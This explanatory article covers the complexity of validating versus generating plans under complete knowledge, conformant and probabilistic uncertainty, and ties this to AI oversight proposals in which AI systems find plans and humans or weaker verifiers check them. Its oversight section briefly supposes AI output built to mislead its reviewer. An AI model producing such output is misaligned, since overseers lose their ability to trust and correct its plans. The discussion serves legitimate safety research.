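# Human review when checking a plan under uncertainty is hard and finding one is harder

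## Finding a plan and checking a plan

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how computers can find a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. A warehouse planner, for instance, takes a description of the shelves, robots and orders and returns a list of movements. Finding such a list can require an enormous search. Checking an existing list is often far quicker, and a checker who knows everything about the starting situation only has to simulate the movements.

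AI safety researchers have built on this difference. If AI systems become better at planning than the people who use them, those people might still keep control by reviewing each plan before anyone acts on it. But in practice, planners rarely have complete knowledge, and uncertainty makes checking a plan hard too. Checking is still easier than finding by the measures of complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require.

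### A plan in three steps

A planning model is a formal description of the possible states, the actions and their effects, the starting knowledge and the goal. Lin, Olz and colleagues, in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification, (Bounded) Plan-Optimality Verification* (2024), define the simplest version, in which the starting knowledge is complete and every action has exactly one outcome. A state s is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Each action a has a precondition prec(a), the facts that must hold before anyone can carry it out, a set add(a) of facts that it makes true, and a set del(a) of facts that it makes false. If prec(a) ⊆ s, the action leads from s to the new state

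s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

A plan is a sequence of actions. It works if each action's precondition holds when the action is taken and the final state contains every fact in the goal. Validation means deciding whether a given plan meets its requirement in the model, and generation means finding a plan that does. The yes-or-no form of generation, deciding whether such a plan exists, is called the existence problem.

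Lin and colleagues illustrate one of their proofs with a model of three unnamed facts and three actions. A delivery robot can give it a body. The facts are that the battery is charged, that the robot is at the depot and that the parcel is loaded. Driving to the depot needs a charged battery and drains it. Recharging needs the robot to be at the depot. Loading needs both the depot and a charged battery, and drains the battery again. At the start only the first fact holds, and the goal is a loaded parcel. Someone proposes the plan "drive, recharge, load":

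| Action | True before | Precondition | True after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | charged | charged | at depot |
| Recharge | at depot | at depot | at depot, charged |
| Load | at depot, charged | at depot, charged | at depot, loaded |

Every precondition holds and the parcel ends up loaded, so the plan is valid. If the plan had been "drive, load, recharge", the simulation would have stopped at the second line because the battery would have been drained. Each line takes one comparison of two sets and one update, so the work grows roughly as the number of steps times the number of facts. This is polynomial time, meaning that the work stays below some fixed power of the size of the input.

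A planner has 3³ = 27 sequences of three actions to choose from, and only the one in the table reaches the goal. With 20 actions and 30 steps, there are about 10³⁹ sequences, while checking any one of them still takes 30 lines. These counts exaggerate the difficulty, though, because a sensible planner skips most sequences. For example, the robot has only one possible move at each of its first two steps. Better evidence that finding a plan is hard comes from translating another problem into planning.

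That problem is satisfiability, which asks whether the variables in a logical formula made of clauses such as "x or not y" can be given truth values that make every clause true. In the planning version, each variable has two actions, one that sets it to true and one that sets it to false, and taking either rules out the other. Further actions mark a clause as satisfied once one of its variables has the right value, and the goal is to mark every clause. For n variables and m clauses, a plan of at most n + m steps exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for finding plans would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly, and nobody has a method that does so for all formulas. *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (Behnke and Steinmetz, 2024) uses actions of the same kind to prove the hardness of a more difficult planning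 question, in which two players act in turn.

### The classes

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions into classes by the resources needed to answer them. Six classes matter for planning under uncertainty. In the table, k is the maximum number of steps and θ is the required probability of success, such as 0.9.

| Class | What belongs to it | A planning question in it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Questions that a program can answer in polynomial time | Does this plan reach the goal from the one known starting state? |
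| NP | Questions whose yes answers have short proofs, checkable in polynomial time | Is there a plan of at most k steps? (The plan is the proof.) |
| coNP | Questions whose no answers have such proofs | Is this working plan as short as any? (A shorter plan proves that it is not.) |
| Σ2P | Questions of the form "is there an x such that for all y a quickly checkable condition holds?" | Can one player make a few moves after which no short plan gets an opponent to the opponent's goal? |
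| PP | Questions of whether more than half of all cases satisfy a quickly checkable condition | Does this plan succeed with probability above θ when actions can fail at random? |
| NP^PP | Questions that one could answer by guessing a solution and checking it with an oracle for PP | Is there a plan of at most k steps that succeeds with probability above θ? |

An oracle is an imagined subroutine that answers any question of a given class in one step. Theorists use it to study how hard a problem would be if part of it could be solved instantly. With an oracle for the existence problem, the robot's planner could check whether the robot can reach the goal in two more steps after driving to the depot. If it can, the planner makes "drive" the first action and chooses the next one the same way. For 20 actions and 30 steps, this takes at most 600 questions. Generating a plan is therefore hardly more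 difficult than determining whether one exists, so theorists can study the existence problem and draw conclusions about generation.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Deciding whether there is a plan of at most k steps is NP-complete. It belongs to NP because the plan itself is the short proof, and the translation from satisfiability shows that it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Completeness describes the worst case, so a planner may still take only seconds to solve most of the problems that arise in a warehouse.

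P lies inside both NP and coNP. NP and coNP each lie inside both Σ2P and PP, and NP^PP contains all of these classes. Most complexity theorists believe that P is smaller than NP, but no one has proved it.

*The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 2013) compares checking a plan with deciding whether one exists in the fully known case. Checking is P-complete for some typical representations of the model, while deciding whether a plan of polynomial size exists is NP-complete. The paper treats this as an instance of a more general pattern, in which if checking is complete for some class C, the existence problem is typically complete for NP^C, the class of problems solvable by guessing a plan and using an oracle for C to check it.

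All of this assumes that the plan's length is at most polynomial in the size of the model. Without that limit, even a small model can require a very long plan. For example, if 30 facts behave like the digits of a binary counter and each action counts up by one, getting from all zeros to all ones takes 2³⁰ − 1 steps. That is more than a billion, too many for a reviewer to get through even if each step could be checked at a glance. Behnke and Steinmetz note that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete when there is no length limit. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk add a practical reason for the limit, which is that a plan's existence matters little if nobody could write the plan down. Human review also depends on the limit,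 because a reviewer can't approve a plan that is too long to read.

### The argument for review

The asymmetry suggests that the AI should find plans and people should check them. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) gives it as one of five reasons to believe that people can supervise AI systems that do research on AI safety. "Evaluation is easier than generation", he writes, starting with the complexity classes P and NP. If the two classes differ, as most computer scientists believe, the principle is formally true for a large class of problems. He also gives examples from sports, consumer products and academic peer review. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes upwards of 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12. Even so, separate committees agreed on whether to accept or reject a paper 77% of the time.

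*Oversight*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, extends this inference by arguing that if P ≠ NP, people might be able to delegate safety research itself to AI models, because they could verify the results comparatively easily. This requires the further premise that the particular piece of research is harder to do than to check, since P ≠ NP implies only that some problems are harder to solve than to check. The premise holds for planning with complete knowledge, because deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete and a given plan can be checked by simulating it. Leike himself lists exceptions to the principle and expects work designed to mislead its reviewer to be harder to evaluate. Other researchers dispute whether review depends on the asymmetry at all.

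Several proposals for safe AI build in this division of labour. Eric Drexler, in a 2023 essay from the University of Oxford, argued against handing a large task to a single AI agent that plans and acts on its own. He prefers an "open agency", in which generative models produce many different plans on request, critics (systems that look for flaws in a plan) help to select among them, and separate agents carry out limited pieces of the work. In his later *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, humans choose among the plans with help from AI advisers. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), by David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, separates modelling the world and people's wishes for it from planning against that model, and both from acting. A formal checker would establish bounds on how well a proposed policy performs in the model. AI could speed up the checker but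 could not affect its correctness. The people concerned would then decide whether to go ahead.

Dalrymple has since called that draft largely outdated. Its successor is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research funder ARIA. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme no longer needed to develop specialised models because general-purpose ones were improving so fast. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's current statement of aims, Ammann considers timely international agreement on a checking "gatekeeper" for powerful AI less likely than before. Despite these changes, the programme still gives the search to AI and keeps the checker small, and it looks for certificates that are far easier to check than to find. Drexler relies more on the separation of roles and on competition between systems, and does not appeal to complexity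 classes.

### The reviewer as a polynomial-time checker

To prove anything about review, theorists must represent the reviewer mathematically. They usually treat the reviewer as the "verifier" from the study of proof systems. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes how a powerful but untrusted "prover" convinces this weak verifier that the output of a hard computation is correct. In scalable oversight, which studies how weaker overseers can supervise stronger AI systems, the AI is the prover and a person or a weaker model is the verifier. "Weak" means limited to polynomial time. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the simplest case, a question in NP, where the AI provides a solution along with its answer and the human checks the solution. Under this convention, people can review any plan of polynomial length in a fully known model, however hard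 the plan was to find.

The convention of treating any polynomial-time check as feasible overstates what people can do. A check that takes n³ operations runs in polynomial time, but on a model with n = 1,000 facts it takes a billion operations. A computer performs these in seconds, while a person who managed one per second would need more than thirty years. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) addresses part of this problem for debate, a protocol in which two AI models argue opposite sides before a judge. Earlier work limited the judge to polynomial time but did not analyse how much human attention judging requires. The paper measures this by the number of bits of the debate that the judge has to read.

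People also make mistakes, which the idealised checker never does. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore uses two separate error rates, one for how often a check lets a false claim pass and one for how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. The framing of truthful evidence can also shape how an overseer interprets it, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out. A simulation run by a program has neither weakness, so in the robot's case a reviewer would do better to let a program check the table.

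No machine can entirely take over judging whether the planning model is right. A plan can pass every check and still fail because the real battery drains faster than the modelled one. Ammann expects this work to become more important as automated verification expands, because trust will then depend on the specifications and assumptions, which humans have to audit.

The convention idealises the person and does not specify how capable the AI is. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems (problems at least as hard as everything in NP). A planner that impresses people presumably does so on easier cases, where complexity classes may be a poor guide to how much checking a plan and finding one differ in difficulty.

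The division of labour between finding a plan and checking it is well justified when the model is correct and knowledge is complete, but uncertainty weakens the case for it. If the robot's operator does not know which of 40 facts hold at the start, there are more than a trillion possible starting states, too many to simulate the plan from each. For a plan that must work from every possible starting state, validation is coNP-complete and deciding whether such a plan exists is Σ2P-complete. For a plan that must succeed with a given probability, the two problems are PP-complete and NP^PP-complete. Checking is still the easier task in both cases, but the reviewer can no longer be sure of finishing it in polynomial time. This leaves open whether it still matters that checking is easier than finding when checking is itself intractable.

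## Plans that must work in every possible starting state

Suppose a parcel is on shelf A or shelf B, and the delivery robot has no camera to find out which. Reaching into a shelf loads the parcel if it is there and otherwise changes nothing. The plan "reach into A, reach into B" therefore succeeds wherever the parcel is. Smith and Weld (1998), in *Conformant Graphplan*, call the search for such plans conformant planning. The plans need no sensors and succeed in every possible starting state.

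A conformant plan is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting state, with no observations along the way. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) defines it in terms of ordinary planning problems, in which the starting state is fully known. The starting knowledge is a set of clauses, and a possible starting state is any assignment of truth values that satisfies all of them. Each possible starting state gives one ordinary planning problem, and a conformant plan must solve all of these problems.

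In the previous section's planning model, an action changed the same facts whenever it was possible. The shelf actions are different because reaching into a shelf has a conditional effect, one that depends on the current state. With conditional effects, the same sequence of actions can have different results from different starting states, so simulating it from one state may reveal little about the others.

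### From one quantifier to two

Let works(π, s) mean that plan π, simulated from state s, gets through all its actions and ends in a state that satisfies the goal. For any one plan and any one state, a program can decide this in polynomial time. The two problems are then

validation: for all possible starting states s, works(π, s);

generation: there is a plan π of at most k steps such that for all possible starting states s, works(π, s).

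Validation is in coNP because a refuting state, meaning a possible starting state from which the plan fails, is a short proof of a no answer. A reviewer given such a state can confirm that the starting knowledge allows it and then simulate the plan from there. If actions can also have unpredictable outcomes, the proof lists the outcome of each step too, and it is still short. No comparable proof is known for yes answers, because a reviewer with a conformant plan still has to show that no refuting state exists.

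Generating a plan has the "there is an x such that for all y" form of Σ2P. The plan is limited to k steps, with k at most polynomial in the size of the model, so it is short enough to serve as x. The problem also fits the NP^C pattern that Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk described, with coNP as C. An oracle for coNP can also answer NP questions if yes and no are swapped, so the resulting class is NP^NP, which is another name for Σ2P.

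Having a plan for each starting state doesn't guarantee that a single plan works for all of them. Each shelf has a one-step plan that loads the parcel, but no one-step plan works for both. Deciding whether every starting state has a plan that works for it is a different problem, complete for Π2P, the class of questions of the form "for all x, is there a y such that a quickly checkable condition holds?" In *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning*, Eiter, Faber and colleagues (2001) credit that result to the planning researcher Jussi Rintanen.

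### One construction for both hardness results

These arguments give upper limits on the difficulty. Proving that the problems are as hard as anything in their classes requires translating known hard problems into planning, and one small family of models can be used for both translations.

A planning problem can be built from a logical formula φ(x, y) over two groups of true-or-false variables. The values of y₁, …, yₘ in the starting state are unknown, and every combination is possible. The variables x₁, …, xₙ all start false, and each has an action that sets it to true. One more action, the test, reaches the goal if φ(x, y) is true at that moment and does not reach it otherwise. No action is possible after the test. A plan that can reach the goal therefore sets some subset of the x variables to true and then runs the test.

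For example, let φ = (x₁ or y₁) and (x₂ or not y₁). There is one unknown bit, and there are four plans worth considering:

| Plan | If y₁ is false | If y₁ is true | Conformant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | fails | fails | no |
| Set x₁, test | works | fails | no |
| Set x₂, test | fails | works | no |
| Set x₁, set x₂, test | works | works | yes |

A plan that sets only x₁ satisfies the first clause, but it fails in the starting state where y₁ is true, because the second clause then requires x₂. Setting both bits satisfies both clauses whether y₁ is true or false.

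The hardness proof for validation omits the x bits and uses a plan consisting of the test alone. This plan is conformant exactly when the formula is true for every assignment to y. Deciding whether a formula has this property is a standard coNP-complete problem, so validation is coNP-complete too. The hardness proof for generation keeps the x bits. A conformant plan exists exactly when some x makes φ(x, y) true for all y, and deciding this for arbitrary formulas is the standard Σ2P-complete problem.

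The rule that nothing can follow the test is essential. Suppose φ is true exactly when x₁ and y₁ have the same value. No single value of x₁ makes φ true for both values of y₁, so there should be no conformant plan. But if the robot could repeat the test, the sequence "test, set x₁, test" would be a conformant plan, because it would reach the goal at the first test when y₁ is false and at the second when y₁ is true.

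The example is an easy case because its formula is a list of clauses joined by "and". Such a formula is true for all y only if each clause is, so a reviewer can check the clauses one at a time. Checking is harder when φ is a list of alternatives joined by "or". The same condition in that form is (x₁ and not y₁) or (x₂ and y₁). With both x bits set, the first alternative holds when y₁ is false and the second holds when y₁ is true, so only together do they cover every starting state. It is much harder to confirm that hundreds of alternatives over 40 unknown bits cover every case. Eiter and colleagues use this form in their proof, where the plan reaches the goal if the final values violate at least one clause of a given formula.

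In validation, the plan has already fixed x, and the question is whether φ(x, y) holds for all y. In generation, the question is whether there is an x such that φ(x, y) holds for all y. The residual gap, the difference in complexity class that remains when validation is itself intractable, therefore comes from one existential quantifier, which stands for the choice of the plan.

Exhaustive trial gives an idea of how much running time that quantifier can add. With 40 bits of each kind, a computer that simulates a billion runs per second can test one plan from all 2⁴⁰ starting states in about 18 minutes. Testing all 2⁴⁰ choices of x in the same way would take about 38 million years. These times only illustrate the gap, because better methods exist for both tasks and no one has proved that the two classes differ at all.

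Several groups arrived at these results at about the same time. In 1999, Haslum and Jonsson showed in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* that polynomial memory is enough to decide whether a conformant plan of polynomial length exists. They left open whether the problem was PSPACE-hard. In 2000, Chitta Baral, Vladik Kreinovich and Raúl Trejo proved that it is Σ2P-complete for deterministic actions taken one at a time. Hudson Turner published matching results in 2002 for models written in ordinary propositional logic. Eiter and colleagues consider the agreement with Turner natural because their rule language has the same computational complexity as classical logic.

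Later researchers treat the result as settled. Fandinno, Faber and Gelfond (2021), in *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications*, use conformant planning to show how to program problems at the level of Σ2P. Behnke and Steinmetz relate conformant planning to their own two-player planning problem, which is also Σ2P-complete. Its quantifiers have the same order, with x as the first player's moves and y as the opponent's possible replies.

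### Checking as a special case of finding

Validation can also be translated directly into generation. Given a model and a proposed plan a₁, …, aₖ, the translation adds a step counter made of new facts t₀, …, tₖ, of which only t₀ is true at the start. It replaces the model's actions with k new ones. The i-th new action does what aᵢ does, but it also requires tᵢ₋₁, removes it and adds tᵢ. The translation also adds tₖ to the goal. The only sequence that can reach this goal is the k new actions in order, which corresponds to the proposed plan. The new model therefore has a conformant plan exactly when the proposed plan is valid in the old one.

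In the example, the plan "set x₁, test" produces a model with two actions that can only be taken in that order. A planner that always answers the existence problem correctly would report that this model has no plan, which amounts to rejecting the proposal. Any such planner can therefore also validate plans, with the addition of only k new actions and k + 1 new facts. In the worst case, validation is no harder than generation for any kind of model that can express the counter.

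The translation compares whole classes of problems, and in a single model validating a plan can be harder than generating one. If the x and y model also had an action that reaches the goal directly from every state, generating a plan would be trivial, because that action alone is a complete plan. Validating an elaborate plan that ends in the test would still be as hard as before. A reviewer given such a plan would do better to reject it and use the single action.

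### Models with harder moves and longer plans

Eiter and colleagues studied how much the classes depend on the kind of model. Their planning language, K, describes what a planner knows, so a fact can be true, false or unknown. They call conformant plans "secure" and their validation "security checking". They varied how difficult it is to recognise a legal move and how long a plan may be.

In many models, it is easy to check whether a move is legal, because the action's precondition either holds or does not and a simple rule gives the next state. But the rules of K can express constraints that the next state as a whole must satisfy. For example, if a warehouse has to rearrange its remaining stock after every delivery under a long list of weight and space rules, deciding whether any permitted arrangement exists may be as hard as satisfiability. Eiter and colleagues call a model "proper" if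 a program can decide in polynomial time whether a given move has a legal successor state.

| Legal moves | Plan length | Checking | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to recognise | Constant, several actions per step | coNP | Σ2P |
| Easy to recognise | Constant, one action per step | coNP | Dᴾ |
| Easy to recognise | Any number, written in binary | coNP | NEXPTIME |
| Hard to recognise | Constant, several actions per step | Π2P | Σ3P |
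| Hard to recognise | Constant, one action per step | Π2P | Π2P |
| Hard to recognise | Any number, written in binary | Π2P | NEXPTIME |

Each problem in the table is complete for the class shown. Σ3P questions have the form "there is an x such that for all y there is a z", which has one more quantifier than the Σ2P form. Dᴾ questions join one NP question and one coNP question with "and". NEXPTIME is the exponential counterpart of NP, so its yes answers have proofs of at most exponential length that a program can check in exponential time.

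When legal moves are hard to recognise, both problems rise by one level because refuting a plan becomes harder. A critic who objects that the warehouse plan gets stuck after the third delivery has to show that no permitted arrangement exists, and such claims have no known short proof. Validation then has the form "for every way the plan can unfold, there is a legal next state", and generation again adds "there is a plan" in front. Turner noticed that a coNP limit in an early draft by Eiter's group held only if moves were easy to recognise. *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages* (2016) likewise treats Π2P as the general complexity of verifying a conformant plan.

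A reviewer may be unable to tell which half of the table applies, because deciding whether a model is proper is itself intractable. Eiter and colleagues therefore also define a narrower group of "plain" models, which a program can recognise efficiently from the form of their rules. Plain models are deterministic and allow one action at a time, but checking a plan in them is still coNP-complete. This is true even for a one-step plan and for the empty plan, where the question is whether the goal already holds in every possible starting state. The difficulty comes from the number of starting states and has little to do with the plan's length.

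For plans of any length, the request to the planner includes the number of steps, and a billion takes only 30 digits in binary. A short request can therefore require an enormous plan, and deciding whether one exists is NEXPTIME-complete, which rules out any polynomial-time method. Checking stays in the same class as before only because the plan is now part of the input, so a program counts as fast if its running time is polynomial in the plan's length, even when the plan has a billion steps.

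Part of the apparent jump therefore comes from measuring the two problems against inputs of different sizes. In their proof, Eiter and colleagues check an exponentially long plan by computing every possible state after each step. This takes time exponential in the size of the model. To find a plan, the procedure first guesses one and then runs the same check, so the two problems again differ in whether the plan must be chosen.

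Haslum and Jonsson showed that, with no limit on plan length, deciding whether a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that it can require an exponential amount of memory. They also found the greatest length that a planner needs to consider. After each step, the planner can track the set of states that are still possible, and a plan that reaches the same set twice contains a detour that can be removed. With n facts there are 2ⁿ states and 2^(2ⁿ) sets of states, so no plan needs more than 2^(2ⁿ) steps. For n = 10, this limit has 309 digits.

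Rintanen's *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* gives a simpler proof of the same hardness result and shows how uncertainty adds to the difficulty. The proof uses planning to simulate a computer with an exponentially long memory tape. The model is far too small to describe every cell of the tape, so it describes only one, and the planner does not know which. The plan lists the computer's operations in order. If it misrepresents the contents of any cell, it fails in the starting state where that cell is the one the model describes, so a conformant plan has to be right about the whole tape.

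### Where the extra quantifier costs nothing

In two situations, deciding whether a plan exists is in the same complexity class as checking a given plan, or nearly the same. One appears in the table, where the length is constant and the planner takes one action per step. With 20 actions and three steps, counting "do nothing" as an option at each step, there are at most 21³ = 9,261 plans. To prove that none of them works, we can list, for each plan, one starting state from which it fails. That list is long for a person, but when the number of steps is constant, it grows only polynomially with the number of actions.

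"No" answers to the existence problem then have short proofs, as "no" answers to the checking problem do. The table still shows Dᴾ for proper models because the planner must also confirm that the starting knowledge is consistent, meaning that at least one starting state is possible. Where moves are hard to recognise, checking and finding are both Π2P-complete, so there is no gap between them. The gap returns if several actions are allowed in one step, because n set actions can be combined in 2ⁿ ways. It also returns if the number of steps can grow with the model.

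The other situation arises even with complete knowledge, when the goal is complicated enough. In *Computational Complexity of Planning with Temporal Goals*, Baral, Kreinovich and Trejo consider goals that refer to the whole course of events. If the goal concerns only what actually happens, such as a spy plane reaching its target undetected, checking a plan is tractable and finding one is NP-complete. A goal can also concern what could have happened, for example that a robot could return to its path with a single action whenever it strays. For unrestricted goals of this second type, checking and finding are both PSPACE-complete.

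This happens because a PSPACE question may already contain a polynomial number of alternating "for all" and "there is" clauses, so adding one more in front does not change its class. The extra quantifier raises the class only when checking uses a small, fixed number of them, as conformant validation does. Baral and colleagues also show that the gap returns if the goal considers only courses of events that differ from the actual one at no more than some fixed number of moments. Checking is then tractable again, and finding is NP-complete. The robot's goal of returning after a single correction meets this condition.

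### The same form in system verification

The pattern "there is a plan such that for all starting states" also appears, in other terms, when engineers verify computer systems. *On Conformant Planning and Model-Checking of ∃∗∀∗ Hyperproperties* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) proves that conformant planning can be translated into a family of verification problems about hyperproperties, and vice versa. A hyperproperty is a requirement that relates several runs of a system to one another. Many security requirements are hyperproperties, because detecting a leak requires comparing what an outsider sees in different runs.

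Beutner and Finkbeiner's main example is non-inference, which requires that for every run of the system, there is another run that looks the same from outside but has a meaningless dummy value as its secret input. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether any real secret was present. The requirement fails if there is a run such that every other run either looks different or contains a real secret. This condition has the same form as conformant planning, and Beutner and Finkbeiner turn it into a planning problem. The planner's actions determine the first run step by step, while unpredictable effects determine the second. The planner reaches the goal once the two runs look different or the second contains a real secret. A conformant plan for this model demonstrates that the system leaks.

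The plan has to be conformant because the first run must be chosen without regard to the second. An earlier translation by the same researchers let the planner observe and react, so it could fail to detect that a system met a requirement. Conformant planning can also be translated into verification, since a conformant plan exists exactly when the planning model has a run such that every run with the same actions reaches the goal. These models place the uncertainty in the effects of actions, but they can also represent an unknown starting state by having an unpredictable first step select it. The translations preserve the order of the quantifiers, but they do not limit the length of plans, so they do not place every such verification problem in Σ2P.

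Beutner and Finkbeiner built a prototype that translated standard planning problems into verification problems within seconds, but existing verification tools could not solve the translated problems, even medium-sized ones. They attribute this to the tools' search for the first run, which in effect explores all candidates, whereas planning programs use rules of thumb to decide which to try first.

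## Plans that must succeed with a given probability

Often no plan works in every case. If the delivery robot's gripper drops one parcel in ten, all of a plan's attempts could fail, however many it includes. No conformant plan exists, but the operator can still ask for a plan that usually works. Under a probabilistic requirement, a plan must reach the goal with probability above a threshold θ. If θ = 0.95, one attempt is not enough because it succeeds with probability 0.9, but two independent attempts raise the probability to 0.99.

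In 1998, Littman and colleagues determined how hard it is to check such plans and to find them. In their models, an action can lead to several next states, each with a known probability. A plan's success probability is the total probability of all runs that end in the goal.

### A sand castle in three steps

The example is a person building a sand castle on a beach. Two facts describe the situation: whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle. At the start there is neither, and the goal is to have a castle. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2 and has no effect if there already is one. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/4 without a moat and 1/2 with one, because the moat holds back the waves. A finished castle stays up, but if an attempt behind a moat fails, the moat collapses half the time.

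Take the plan "dig, dig, erect". After one dig there is a moat with probability 1/2, and after two with probability 3/4. The plan therefore succeeds with probability

3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375.

The same kind of calculation gives the values of all eight three-step plans. Every probability in this model is a multiple of 1/4, so each step can be split into four equally likely branches, which gives 4³ = 64 equally likely runs for each plan.

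| Plan | Success probability | Successful runs out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Dig, dig, dig | 0 | 0 |
| Erect, dig, dig | 0.25 | 16 |
| Dig, erect, dig | 0.375 | 24 |
| Dig, dig, erect | 0.4375 | 28 |
| Erect, erect, dig | 0.4375 | 28 |
| Erect, dig, erect | 0.53125 | 34 |
| Dig, erect, erect | 0.5625 | 36 |
| Erect, erect, erect | 0.578125 | 37 |

The best plan does not include digging a moat. A moat doubles an attempt's chance of success, but digging one takes up one of the three steps and fails half the time.

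A reviewer who receives "dig, dig, erect" with θ = 0.5 can calculate its success probability, 0.4375, and reject it, but the calculation doesn't show whether another plan would pass. Three others do, and finding them requires searching the alternatives. With 30 steps instead of three, there are 2³⁰ plans, more than a billion, but evaluating one only requires updating the probabilities of four states 30 times.

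Evaluation is this quick only because the model has four states. Each additional fact doubles the number of states, and a plan may spread its probability over all of them.

### Checking a plan by counting runs

In the right-hand column of the table, evaluating a plan is a PP problem, which means deciding whether more than half of all cases pass a quick check. Each case is one run of the plan with every random outcome fixed in advance, and the check is a single simulation to see whether the run reaches the goal. With θ = 1/2, the plan "dig, erect, erect" passes because 36 of its 64 runs succeed.

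Other thresholds need padding. With θ = 1/4, a plan passes if more than 16 of the 64 runs succeed. Adding 64 dummy cases, 48 of which count as successes, changes the test to whether more than 64 of 128 cases succeed. The same method works for any model whose probabilities have a reasonable number of digits, so evaluation is in PP.

Littman and colleagues prove that evaluation is also as hard as anything in PP by translating a problem called MAJSAT into planning. The problem is to decide whether a majority of the possible truth assignments satisfy a formula made of clauses. The planning model has a single action, "evaluate", which sets every variable by a fair coin toss, evaluates the clauses and reaches the goal if all of them are true. The success probability of the one-step plan equals the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, so it exceeds 1/2 exactly when a majority do. The action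 resembles the test in the previous section's x and y construction, with coin tosses in place of unknown starting bits.

The threshold θ determines what a reviewer has to establish. Suppose a plan involves m coin tosses, so each case has probability 2⁻ᵐ. With θ = 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, a plan passes only if it succeeds in every case, which is the requirement for a conformant plan, and checking it is a coNP question. With θ = 0, one successful case is enough, and checking is an NP question with that case as the short proof. At thresholds in between, the reviewer needs to know how many cases succeed, so finding one success or one failure is not enough. With 40 coin tosses and θ = 1/2, a plan with exactly 2³⁹ successful cases fails the requirement and a plan with one more meets it. Simulating a few thousand runs gives a good estimate for most plans but can't distinguish these two plans.

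Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time program with an oracle for PP can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a family of classes that includes Σ2P. Anyone with a perfect, instant checker for probabilistic plans could therefore use it to find conformant plans in polynomial time.

### Finding a plan

For the existence problem, Littman and colleagues introduce a variant of MAJSAT called E-MAJSAT, with "E" for "exists". E-MAJSAT divides the formula's variables into two groups, and the problem is to decide whether some setting of the first group satisfies the formula for a majority of assignments to the second. This is ordinary satisfiability when every variable is in the first group and MAJSAT when every variable is in the second.

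The planning version keeps the action "evaluate", which now tosses coins only for the second group, and adds one action for each variable in the first group that sets it to true. Take the formula (x or y₁) and (not x or y₁ or y₂), where the planner controls x and coins decide y₁ and y₂:

| Plan | Coin outcomes that satisfy the formula | Success probability | Above 1/2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | no |
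| Set x, evaluate | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | yes |

Both plans fail when y₁ and y₂ come up false, so this model has no conformant plan, but it has a plan that succeeds more than half the time. As in the x and y construction, no action after the evaluation can reach the goal, so the planner can't toss the coins again. The sand castle model allows repeated attempts, which is why three in a row work so well there.

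Plan existence is in NP^PP because one can guess a plan and use a PP oracle to evaluate it. This takes only one query, whereas an NP^PP computation may query its oracle many times. Torán showed in 1991 that a single PP query after the guess is always enough. Littman and colleagues use this result to prove that E-MAJSAT is NP^PP-complete, and the translation from E-MAJSAT to planning shows that plan existence is also NP^PP-hard.

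This is the clearest case of the NP^C pattern from the first section, where C is the class for which evaluating a plan is complete. If plans are short enough to write down, deciding whether a good enough plan exists is in NP^C, because one can guess a plan and then evaluate it. The pattern also requires the problem to be NP^C-hard, which needs a separate proof for each plan form and is false for some.

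The reductions above use clauses of any length. When clause length is bounded, the same pattern appears at a lower level of complexity. Akmal and Williams (2021), in *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time*, proved that if every clause has at most k variables, for any fixed k, a program can decide in linear time whether at least half of all assignments satisfy the formula. Many earlier papers had stated or assumed that this problem was intractable.

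Part of the argument for k = 3 is simple. A clause with three variables rules out one assignment in eight. Six such clauses that share no variables leave at most (7/8)⁶, or about 45%, of all assignments, so any formula that contains them fails. Every other formula has a set of at most five clauses such that each remaining three-variable clause shares a variable with at least one of them. The program can try all the values of the variables in that set, though the formulas that remain take more work. The proof gives a linear-time algorithm, but its constant factor is above 10¹¹⁸, which is far too large for practical use. Akmal and Williams did not try to reduce it.

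The corresponding version of E-MAJSAT is NP-complete for every k ≥ 3. Checking thus drops from PP to P and finding drops from NP^PP to NP, so a gap between them remains. Adding a single clause of unlimited length makes the counting problem PP-complete again for k ≥ 4. Planning models can express such clauses, so evaluating plans in general is as hard as before.

The difficulty can depend on whether a plan must succeed with probability above θ, as Littman and colleagues require, or at least θ, as Goldsmith and colleagues require in the shorter version of this work that they presented in 1997. The two questions are equally hard for formulas with clauses of any length. With at most four variables per clause, the "at least half" question is tractable, while the "more than half" question is NP-complete. In the "more than half" case, finding a plan is no harder than checking one. A yes answer to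 the checking question has a short proof, and a planner can guess the plan and the proof together, so finding is also in NP.

### Which plan forms keep the gap

So far the plans have been fixed sequences. Littman and colleagues also consider plans that branch, loop or leave the order of some steps open, and they evaluate each form in two kinds of model. A listed model names every state and gives a table of transition probabilities for each action. A compact model describes states by facts, as the examples above do, so a short description can cover exponentially many states.

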